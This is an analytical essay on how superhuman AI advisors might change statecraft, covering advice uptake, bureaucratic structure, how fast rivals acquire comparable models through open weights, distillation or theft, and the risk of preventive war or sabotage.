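Leaders can also choose among the advice they receive. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a memorandum warning President Johnson against escalating the war in Vietnam. Johnson escalated it the next year. CIA analysts were already criticising the results of bombing in the region, but the agency sometimes sent more hopeful reports, and in June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, drew Johnson's attention to one of them. A leader with a single AI advisor would have fewer opinions to choose from, but he could keep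 rephrasing his question until he got the answer he wanted.

Leaders do follow advice, however. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, found that advisors' own dispositions shape foreign policy through the advice they give, even after allowing for the leader's disposition. This finding does not show that the most accurate advisors have the most influence.

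### Agencies that do not share

Betts doubted that reorganising agencies would prevent such failures. After the 1973 war, Israelis proposed a special intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central unit to evaluate intelligence. The United States already had a counterpart to each of these and had also failed to foresee the war.

Tyler Jost, a political scientist, is more hopeful about organisation. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro, 2025) reviews his book *Bureaucracies at War*, which covers 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Jost looked at whether diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers could get information to the leader and check one another's information. He calls a country's institutions integrated if officials could do both, siloed if they could reach the leader but not check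 one another's information, and fragmented if the leader shut them out.

By Jost's count, states have failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the crises they have started since the Second World War. States with integrated institutions failed less often, and the difference is statistically significant, though not necessarily large. The type of institution was also a better predictor of how well leaders handled crises than whether the country was a democracy. But leaders choose their institutions, and those who trust their officials enough to choose integrated ones may do better for other reasons, such as calmer politics at home.

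Comparisons within one country help with this problem, and they are possible because nearly two in five leaders changed from one type of institution to another, most of them after years in office. Jost's *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* compares Mao Zedong's decisions in 1962 and 1969. In 1962, when China feared an invasion by the Nationalists on Taiwan, Mao consulted his officials. By 1969 he doubted their loyalty and had cut himself off from them. He thought that ambushing Soviet troops on the border would make Moscow ease tensions, while Chinese diplomats quietly questioned how serious the Soviet threat was. The ambush led instead to a dangerous crisis. The change in institutions was not the only difference between the two cases, because in 1969 Mao also faced a different opponent and China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution.

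Siloed institutions cause a different kind of mistake. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved an incursion into Indian-held Kashmir, believing that other governments would not object strongly. Pakistani diplomats knew that they would. Officials could brief the prime minister, but they had few ways to see and challenge what the army told him.

A leader may prefer worse advice from people who cannot threaten him. Officials who know enough to correct a leader also know enough to embarrass him in public or, in some countries, to overthrow him.

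A leader who excludes an agency loses its particular expertise. Robert Schub's *Informing the Leader* analysed 5,400 texts from American crises in the Cold War. Some advisors concentrated on an adversary's politics, and others on its military strength, which is easier to assess. Advisors' agencies affected what information they gave and how much uncertainty they conveyed, but not which policies they recommended. A president who hears mostly from the armed forces may therefore get assessments that understate the uncertainty. Schub thinks limited input from expert agencies helps explain why President George W. Bush went to war in Iraq with inaccurate expectations.

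Mastro objects that officials often lack clear information too, and that leaders misread even accurate reports. Leaders tend to trust their impressions from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence agencies trust the indicators they know how to measure, such as weapons. The American Interest's *Don't Retire the National Security Act* (2017) likewise blames American failures since 1947 much more on politics and misjudgement than on how the government is organised. These objections limit Jost's claim but do not refute it. Betts's argument that better organisation cannot prevent failures is compatible with Jost's claim, which is only that it makes them less common.

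### Laws, budgets and orders

A leader who accepts good advice may still have to wait for money and legal authority. On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a military AI strategy stating that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief reports that funding did not follow. Congress passed a defence act with dozens of AI provisions, but defence analysts say it falls well short of the legal framework the armed forces need.

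The Cipher Brief adds that China can put its technology companies to work for its armed forces immediately, while the United States has to pass a bill first. But China can also make mistakes more quickly, and if Jost is right, its leaders have often lacked the candid advice they needed to decide which orders to give.

The orders can then change meaning on their way to the people who will carry them out. This matters especially in diplomacy, where a ministry or embassy may send a foreign government a different message from the one the leader intended. Jost (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, calls this "transmission noise". Suppose an advisor recommends a firm but private warning. If the defence ministry announces it in public, the rival's leaders may refuse to back down to avoid looking weak, and the advice will have failed even though the leader accepted it.

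Armed forces also have to assimilate AI, and Danzig thinks this assimilation matters more to AI's military impact than the technology itself. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that it requires clean data, secure places to run the software, clear authority to use it, human accountability, and connections to older systems not designed for AI. He says most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use.

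The same report notes that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly try to cut. This is less of a problem for an advisor in the capital than for the units that need its advice. Units that lose contact have to rely on what they practised beforehand.

### Why inventors often gain less than adopters

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains why the inventors of a military technology often don't benefit most from it. Under his adoption-capacity theory, who benefits depends on how much money an innovation requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. Rich, established powers do well with innovations that mainly cost money. When an innovation requires new careers, training and habits, armed forces do better if they experiment a lot, define their purpose broadly and have not spent generations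 perfecting one way of fighting.

The aircraft carrier fits this theory well. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. But that April the government had transferred the navy's aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, whose leaders cared more about bombers, and the navy did not regain full control of them until 1939. The US Navy set up its own aviation bureau in 1921, and a few years later Congress required it to put officers trained in aviation in command of its carriers. In November 1940 Britain attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto with 21 biplanes from one carrier. Thirteen months later Japan sent about 350 aircraft from six carriers to Pearl Harbor.

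Britain had the money and the idea first, so the long division of control between its navy and air force explains a good deal of why it fell behind. The cost of fighters to defend its cities also held it back, as did fighting Germany for more than two years before the United States entered the war.

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, do most for a country's power when they spread throughout the economy. In his view, training many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology matters more than inventing it or dominating one new industry.

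Ding's theory helps explain why the United States pulled ahead of its rivals in the decades before 1914. Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but dyes were a small part of the economy. British engineers had pioneered precision machine tools, but American firms used them much more widely to make interchangeable parts for sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Ding gives much of the credit to American training in mechanical engineering. The United States also had abundant raw materials and a huge home market, so we can't tell from this case alone how much of its lead came from engineers.

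Horowitz's theory is the better guide to the diplomatic and military effects of an advisor, because these would depend mainly on how far a small number of officials changed their habits to use its advice. Ding's is better for the economic effects, which would depend on thousands of firms and public bodies. If advice is cheap but using it well requires a lot of reorganisation, Horowitz's theory implies that small, flexible governments could gain more than old, powerful ones.

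### Faster work and little more output

Evidence from software companies and developers also suggests that the gains from AI shrink on the way to finished products. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

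A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest goes to deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 77% of the time it used to (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), so a team can make 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. The 36% was chosen to fit the result, and other explanations are possible, such as AI producing code that nobody needs.

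Analysis may take up only a small share of the time between a government noticing a problem and acting on it. If that share is a tenth, instant advice would speed up the whole process by only about 11%. But this calculation leaves out the quality of the advice, which is the main attraction of a superhuman advisor. A single warning against launching a disastrous invasion could be worth more than a thousand reports, and the government would need no extra capacity to follow it.

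Pruet and colleagues estimate that American AI chips could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They acknowledge that this has not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because AI is not capable enough or because people have not learned how to use it. They compare AI today to early electricity in factories, where owners first swapped the central engine that drove all the machines for an electric motor. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

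### Could an advisor fix the government too?

An advisor could address many of these obstacles itself by fitting its plans to the government it serves, much as Keren's chess helper allowed for the weak players who would finish the game. If an army cannot coordinate attacks in three places, a good advisor would recommend a plan that needs an attack in only one. If lawmakers will not vote more money, it would look for a plan that uses what the ministries already have.

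An AI advisor could also supply some of the capacity a state lacks. Betts worked briefly on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates American foreign and defence policy, and never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work. An AI system could read all of them and compare the army's claims with the embassy's. Once the leader had decided, it could draft the bill, the budget and each agency's instructions in an afternoon, check that they were consistent, and ask every week which orders people had carried out. It could also find out which approvals had delayed earlier projects and suggest which to abolish.

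An AI advisor might weaken the trade-off that Jost describes. A system that reliably did what the leader wanted would not resign in protest, brief a newspaper or join a coup. A leader who feared his officials might therefore accept unwelcome facts from an AI that he would not let a minister tell him. But the people who run the system could still threaten him, so he would have to trust them.

Even modest improvements of this kind would add up. In the earlier example, a recommendation produced a better result only if four independent conditions held, each with a probability of 70%, so it succeeded about 24% of the time. If the advisor raised two of those probabilities to 85%, the chance that leaders accept its advice and the chance that the state carries it out, the success rate would rise to about 35% (0.85² × 0.7²). Nearly 50% more good recommendations would succeed, even if the strategy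 itself were no better.

Some limits would remain. An advisor can compare only the reports it receives, and officials whom a leader has shut out have little reason to gather good information. A law still needs votes from people who may lose by it. The advisor could design compensation for them, but some would rather keep their power than be paid to give it up. The leader may be one of them, and could refuse a reform for fear of losing office even if he understood that it would strengthen the country.

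Physical work also takes time. A better plan can get a shipyard finished sooner, but workers still have to build it, and pilots still have to practise flying. Trust also builds slowly when the results of advice take years to appear. AI systems already out-argue skilled debaters in text, so an advisor might persuade a sceptical leader sooner by arguing well. But the leader would have good reason to be wary, because a persuasive system can make bad advice sound convincing too.

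### Small capable states and large clumsy ones

These limits favour states where few people have to agree and officials can carry out what they decide. Some small states are also ahead in using AI. The Cipher Brief, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports adoption rates of 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 28% in the United States, which ranks 24th despite having many of the leading AI companies. These figures cover civilian use and don't measure how well people use AI.

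However, following more of an advisor's recommendations does not make up for a large difference in size. Suppose that following all of its economic recommendations would add one percentage point to a country's annual growth. A small state that carries out 80% of them gains 0.8 points, and a large state that carries out 30% gains 0.3. If the large economy starts 20 times as big and the two would otherwise grow at the same rate, the advice adds 7.5 times as much output in the large state in the first year. The small state would need about 600 years to catch up.

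Capable states could gain a larger advantage if AI also causes frequent accidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that success over time depends on the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He uses four scenarios to show how countries that cope well with such losses could outperform the one that first developed the best systems. The scenarios show that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

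A small state would benefit most from good advice in negotiations, where a minister and a few diplomats can act on it without a large army or economy. It would benefit least in a long war against a much larger neighbour, which can waste a lot of its strength and keep fighting. In a short crisis, good preparation might still let the small state deter an invasion.

Large states can avoid some of their own weaknesses by using an advisor for tasks that only a few people have to carry out. In 1921 Hughes could hold out for a 10:6 ratio without reorganising the navy or waiting for a new budget, but keeping the advantage he had won required money from Congress every year.

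## How quickly would rivals obtain comparable advisors?

A major rival such as China would probably obtain a comparable advisor within a year, if its developers keep following American ones as closely as they did in 2026. The best models that anyone could download that year were mostly four to seven months behind the best models overall. These figures cover general ability and hacking, and nobody seems to have measured the lag in strategic advice. A rival can download a model, build one, train one on a better model's answers, steal one, recruit people who know how to make one, or buy access.

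### Downloading an open model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download and run it. A foreign ministry could install one on its own computers and ask it secret questions without the developer seeing them, and the developer could never take it back. But developers keep the weights of the most capable models private, so a state that relies on downloads must wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

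In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI measured how long open models take to catch up with the best models, using an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, they found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The gap averaged four months. It would have averaged six if they had required the open model to score higher, instead of allowing for uncertainty in the scores.

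Six months is probably the better estimate. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI dates those models to August 2025 and April 2026, so OpenAI took more than eight months to improve that much.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares older closed models with GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole computer networks, it got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI warns that these results don't apply to other abilities, so a government can't use them to estimate how far behind an open model would be at forecasting or negotiation.

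| What the test measured | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The two latest measurements of the gap, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are longer than the four months it found in May, but they come from narrower tests and so don't prove that the gap has widened. There is another reason to suspect that it has widened in hacking. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had recorded, and AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat them on the same schedule. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3,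 which the Chinese company Moonshot had released in July. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 set a record for open models but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

### Building one independently

A state or its companies can also train their own model if they have data, thousands of advanced chips and researchers who know how to use them. The follower has an easier job than the leader because it knows the result is possible and can read much of the research behind it. A country starting from nothing would still take years, but Chinese companies already have experience building models. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai was founded in 2019 and released its first GLM model in 2021, and the simplest explanation for its latest results is that the company is very good at its work.

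Chips are the main obstacle for rivals. The United States restricts their sale to China, so some Chinese developers rent computing power in other countries. A rule meant to close this route took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.

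According to people familiar with the company, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). If other Chinese developers were slowed as much and American ones kept their pace, a six-month lag could grow to a year. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that analysts expect the lag to widen for now, and that chips from the Chinese company Huawei may fill part of the gap by 2027.

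### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer could send the stronger model 100,000 negotiation problems, record how it reasons through each, and train its own model to reason the same way. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A rival that does this avoids much of the trial and error that went into the original model, but copies only the skills shown in the answers it collects.

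In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to them more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

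Anthropic's later figures were much larger. Tom's Hardware reports a letter to senators in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was attributing 151 million to Alibaba from May to July, and 23 million to Moonshot. Either Alibaba's campaign grew sharply in July or Anthropic initially missed most of it. Alibaba allegedly added an instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, then trained its Qwen models on the results.

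On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six Chinese companies, described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. Some of the details are wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train two of its own, including R1, which came out in early 2025. But GPT-5 was not released until August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. These errors do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to accept every detail.

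China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July it had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (The News International, *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*). That month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, separately accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture (The Indian Express, *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*). Both claims could be true, since a developer can improve its model's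 architecture and also train on a rival's answers.

The American government has made more threats than it has carried out. In April Kratsios promised to find ways to punish offenders, and a House committee unanimously backed a bill that would allow sanctions (The New Indian Express, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By mid-October it had blacklisted nobody over distillation, writes Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November the Commerce Department added a Singapore unit of Alibaba to the list, but Eastland and Diaz report in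 *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the stated reason was the risk of diverting restricted chips.

Technical defences seem to have had more effect. The September advisory recommended that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, found the model's defences too strong and turned to an older Claude model. Z.ai also missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to one of The Business Times' anonymous sources. Moonshot has reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

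These delays are the best evidence that distillation had been helping, since defences against it would barely slow a company that didn't depend on it. They also suggest that distillation saves months rather than years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that losing it mainly affects the later stage of training, when developers refine an existing model. A developer needs a capable model of its own before it can gain much from another model's answers.

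A government could protect its strategic advisor from distillation by letting only a few trusted officials use it, because outsiders would then have no answers to copy. Outsiders could still distil the commercial model the advisor was based on, if the developer sold access to it.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once. Z.ai's delayed flagship has about three trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up about three terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. The thief would still need powerful computers to run the model, but would not need to know how to make it.

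In 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first Llama model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. Because many people already had the model, the leak is poor evidence of how easily a spy could steal one from a guarded company. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* cites a September 2026 warning from Google's threat researchers that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' assets, including weights and source code. There is little public evidence that a state has stolen a leading closed model's weights, but this is only mildly reassuring because neither the thief nor the company would be likely to disclose a theft.

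In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. They thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to keep out the most capable states. A company can notice the millions of requests involved in distillation and respond, but a single successful theft might leave no such trail. The victim's government could then believe for months that only it had the advisor.

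### People and atomic spies

People who move between companies or countries bring unpublished knowledge with them. Suppose a developer has ten equally promising ways to train a better advisor, each takes a month to try, and only one works. Trying them in random order takes 5.5 months on average. Hiring an engineer who already knows which one works reduces this to one month, even if the engineer brings no files. The saving would be larger if the failed methods were expensive, and much smaller if the new employer lacked the chips to use the right one.

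Some employees of AI companies take files to rivals. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology firms. Such documents could help a rival build its own system but would not contain a finished advisor.

Soviet atomic espionage is the best-known case of people passing on such knowledge. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design used at Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years. A committee of the US Congress estimated the saving at 18 months or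 more in 1951. Soviet scientists tested a better design of their own that same year, two years after the copy, which fits both estimates.

Without the spies, the Soviet Union would probably have needed five or six years to build a bomb instead of four. The spies could not save more time because the Soviets still had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate plutonium, and the shortage of uranium delayed them whatever they knew about the design. A stolen AI model would need less additional work, because the thief would have the finished product and not just the plans. Distillation is closer to the Soviet case, since the copier must still train a model.

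Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying weapons has become harder since the early twentieth century. Germany quickly followed Britain in building all-big-gun battleships after 1906, while China, with far better opportunities for spying, struggled for years to match the engines and stealth of the American F-22 fighter. Gilli and Gilli attribute this to complexity. An advanced aircraft combines so many parts, materials and lines of software that small errors in any of them can ruin the whole, and much of the knowledge needed to avoid those errors exists only in the experience of the aircraft's makers.

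The argument that complex technology is hard to copy applies well to the machines that make AI chips, and fairly well to the organisations that train new models. It does not apply to model weights, because a copied file works exactly like the original, whereas someone who steals a drawing of a jet engine must still master the metalwork. The argument also fits poorly with the measured lags, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones even though developing AI models is complex. This may be partly because AI developers can test a change in days, while an aircraft maker may need years.

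### Buying or borrowing access

An ally or customer can get a comparable advisor almost immediately by buying or being given access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but American companies serve governments and businesses in many friendly countries. A small state threatened by a stronger neighbour could therefore ask an ally for an advisor, as it might now ask for satellite pictures. This could narrow the gap between states with and without advisors faster than any of the other channels.

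A state that buys access to an advisor has to trust the seller, who could withdraw it, supply a weaker version, or read the questions. Users of Chinese chatbots have already given secrets away by accident. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes Anthropic's claim that both companies forwarded customers' requests to Claude without telling them. In one request, a user who Anthropic thought probably belonged to the Chinese army asked about a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Other traffic exposed live login details for a Russian government database.

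A president who asked an AI advisor run by another country how little he could accept in a negotiation would be revealing his limit to that country. Governments made a similar mistake for decades when they bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, which the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. An allied government could avoid this by insisting on running the model on its own computers, but the model's owner would then have to trust that government not to lose or copy the weights.

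### What does not come with a copy

Two states with the same model would not necessarily get equally good advice, because one might have more computing power, although a cabinet would not need much. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them could hold one copy and leave enough memory to run it. The 750 chips that American exporters can provide without reaching the new limit could run about 45 copies. That would be plenty for ministers and their staffs, but far too few to read every intercepted message or simulate millions of possible wars.

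Running costs also vary. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable than the other two, but a state with little money could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help when the state can easily tell a good answer from a bad one, which is often possible in hacking but rarely in diplomacy.

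A state that obtains a rival's model does not get the rival's classified data unless the developers trained the model on them. If the United States and Japan had had identical advisors during the 1921 naval negotiations, the United States would still have had an advantage, because it was reading Japan's telegrams and knew the lowest terms Japan would accept. Equal advisors could make secrets more valuable, because each state could use its advisor to work out the significance of every report it collected. Experience also takes time to acquire, and a leader who has spent a year learning when an advisor tends to be wrong will get more from it than one who has just received it.

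Finally, Edwards and Emberson note that their figure probably understates the gap, because developers do not always release their most capable models. Suppose a government used a new model for six months before the developer released it, and open models caught up six months after that. The government would have had a one-year lead, but anyone comparing public models would have seen a lead of only six months. Outsiders also could not have distilled the model during the first six months, because they could not query it.

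### What is a four-month lead worth?

Suppose the length of task that AI can manage, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles every four months, which is roughly in line with recent estimates. A model L months behind the leader's can then manage tasks 2^(−L/4) times as long. If the leader's model can do a job that would take an expert 40 hours, a model four months behind can do a 20-hour job, one seven months behind about a 12-hour job, and one a year behind only a 5-hour job. The leader's model might be able to prepare a full negotiating plan, while the model a year behind might only be able to summarise the other side's last proposal.

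If a rival stays a fixed number of months behind the leader, the ratio between their models' task lengths stays constant, but a stolen model does not improve by itself. If the leader's task length doubles every four months, a state that steals the leader's model and cannot develop it further will have half the leader's task length after four months and an eighth after a year. To stay level, it would have to keep stealing models or learn to improve them itself, and a state that could improve them would probably have been close behind anyway.

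Doubling the length of the tasks an AI can complete does not double the quality of its advice. A four-month lead might add little to forecasting, just as perfect foresight added little to a good warning system in the first version of the border example. The same lead would matter much more in planning, where seeing one decision further ahead could be enough to trap a rival.

Institutions also take time to adapt to a new tool. Suppose an army needs three years to change its training, planning and equipment to make full use of an advisor. A rival that gets the same model four months later but needs only two and a half years will be ready two months earlier. If both need three years, the first army will be ready only four months before its rival. Once both have adapted, however, switching to a newer model might take only weeks, so the army with access to the better model would have a continuing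 advantage.

Diplomats need much less time. Hughes and the Japanese settled their dispute over the naval ratio in about a month, so a four-month lead would have lasted through the negotiation. A rival that knew it was behind might try to postpone talks until it caught up. But if the leader's advisor was also improving, the rival would be no closer after four months, and the delay would help only if both advisors had become so good that the remaining difference hardly mattered.

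## Would one-sided superhuman advice make war more likely?

A state that expects its rival to gain a superhuman advisor can try to catch up, or attack while it still has a fair chance of winning. Its reason to attack grows with the size and suddenness of the advantage it expects the rival to gain. One-sided advice could also prevent some wars, because a well-advised state is less likely to demand more than its opponent will concede. The risk of war depends heavily on what the state without an advisor believes about the other side's advisor, which it cannot see.

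### Why a rival might attack first

In the earlier example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 100 in a war that would cost each side 10, so fighting now is worth 30 to B (0.4 × 100 − 10). Suppose a new advisor will raise A's chance to 0.9 next year. A would then accept no less than 80 in a settlement (0.9 × 100 − 10), which would leave B with at most 20. B therefore does better by fighting now, even though it will probably lose.

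| A's chance of winning next year | B's share in a settlement next year | Is fighting now, worth 30, better for B? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30–50 | No |
| 0.7 | 20–40 | Only if B expects to bargain badly |
| 0.8 | 10–30 | Yes, unless B gets the best possible terms |
| 0.9 | 0–20 | Yes |

If A's chance of winning is due to rise by more than 0.2, no later settlement can give B as much as fighting now, because the shift outweighs the 20 that the two sides save by avoiding war. With a smaller shift, B's choice depends on how well it expects to bargain. If A's chance rises to 0.7, an even split of the bargaining range would give B 30, the same as fighting now. But A's advisor could hold B to 20 if it had worked out B's reservation point, so skill at negotiation makes even a modest military shift more dangerous.

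A cannot credibly promise B a larger share next year, but it could give B something now. B would need at least 10 on top of the 20 it might get later, or 30 if it expected A to leave it with nothing. Even after giving up 30, A would have 70, compared with 50 from a war. It would be hard to find something worth that much that A could not take back once it was stronger.

A temporary lead creates the same problem for the leader. Suppose A already has its advisor and a 0.9 chance of winning, but B will have an equally good advisor next year, which will return A's chance to 0.6. Fighting now is worth 80 to A, and no settlement next year would give it more than 70. Karl Mueller of RAND notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI) might attack to preserve its advantage.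 If rivals usually catch up within a year, the leader could feel as much pressure to act quickly as the follower.

Pruet and colleagues warn that better awareness can also embolden a state by making it confident of victory. Suppose A's advisor finds a plan of attack that raises A's chance from 0.6 to 0.85, but only if B does not see it coming. War is now worth 75 to A, but B still thinks the chance is 0.6 and will concede no more than 70. A might get better terms by proving that the plan exists, but B would then prepare for it and the plan would stop working. A therefore can't use a plan that depends on surprise to negotiate.

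### Gradual and sudden gains

Pruet and colleagues describe a simple scenario with two nations. One leads in AI and can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI improves gradually as developers put more resources into it, the follower has little reason to attack, because attacking has serious drawbacks and waiting does not bring an unacceptable loss. If AI improves abruptly and quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the follower has a much stronger reason to strike first.

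The example shows why speed matters. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.9 over ten years instead of one. Each year B waits, the value of fighting falls by 3 for B. A can offset this with aid or trade concessions worth 3 a year. If A stops providing them, B can still fight, having lost very little. If the shift happens in one year, A may have to hand over 30 at once, because afterwards B has no way to enforce anything else A has promised.

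Strategic advice could improve gradually or suddenly. AI forecasting has improved in steps over several years, but planning could jump when one side becomes able to foresee a common type of trap. Pruet and colleagues also discuss "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas and ordinary elsewhere. An advisor that was superb at planning military campaigns would frighten a rival even if its economic advice were mediocre.

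Their scenario probably overstates the follower's reason to attack by assuming it can never catch up. A follower that expects to be a year behind only has to get through that year. They also point out that the leader has good reason to preserve its lead in both cases, since AI has benefits beyond defence. An agreement to stay level would therefore be hard to reach even if neither side wanted war.

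### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that fear of falling behind could keep the peace. In their view, any state's attempt to gain sole possession of superintelligence would threaten the others, whether that state succeeded or lost control of the AI. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would not attempt it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

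The sabotage could escalate from covert tampering with a training run to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres or their power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to one another in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on a data centre would be less likely to start a wider war.

For a state that is falling behind, sabotage takes far fewer resources than an invasion. Mueller points out that even a tiny chance of success may justify an attack that takes very few resources. An attack that uses 1 unit of resources and has a 10% chance of preventing a loss of 20 units is worth making, because it prevents a loss of 2 units on average. A 10% risk of retaliation that destroys 10 units would cancel the gain. But a state can hide its part in a cyberattack or an assassination much more easily than in a missile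 strike, which makes the threat of retaliation less convincing.

Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an obvious attack, but sabotage of a rival's AI project would have to come before the danger appeared and rely on intelligence that might be wrong. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers threatening attacks on each other to keep AI in check, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

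The threat would work especially badly against an advisor. Companies train new models all the time, and nobody could say in advance which one would be a superhuman advisor rather than just a good one. A government could then copy that model to a room with about sixteen advanced chips, so destroying the original data centre would achieve little.

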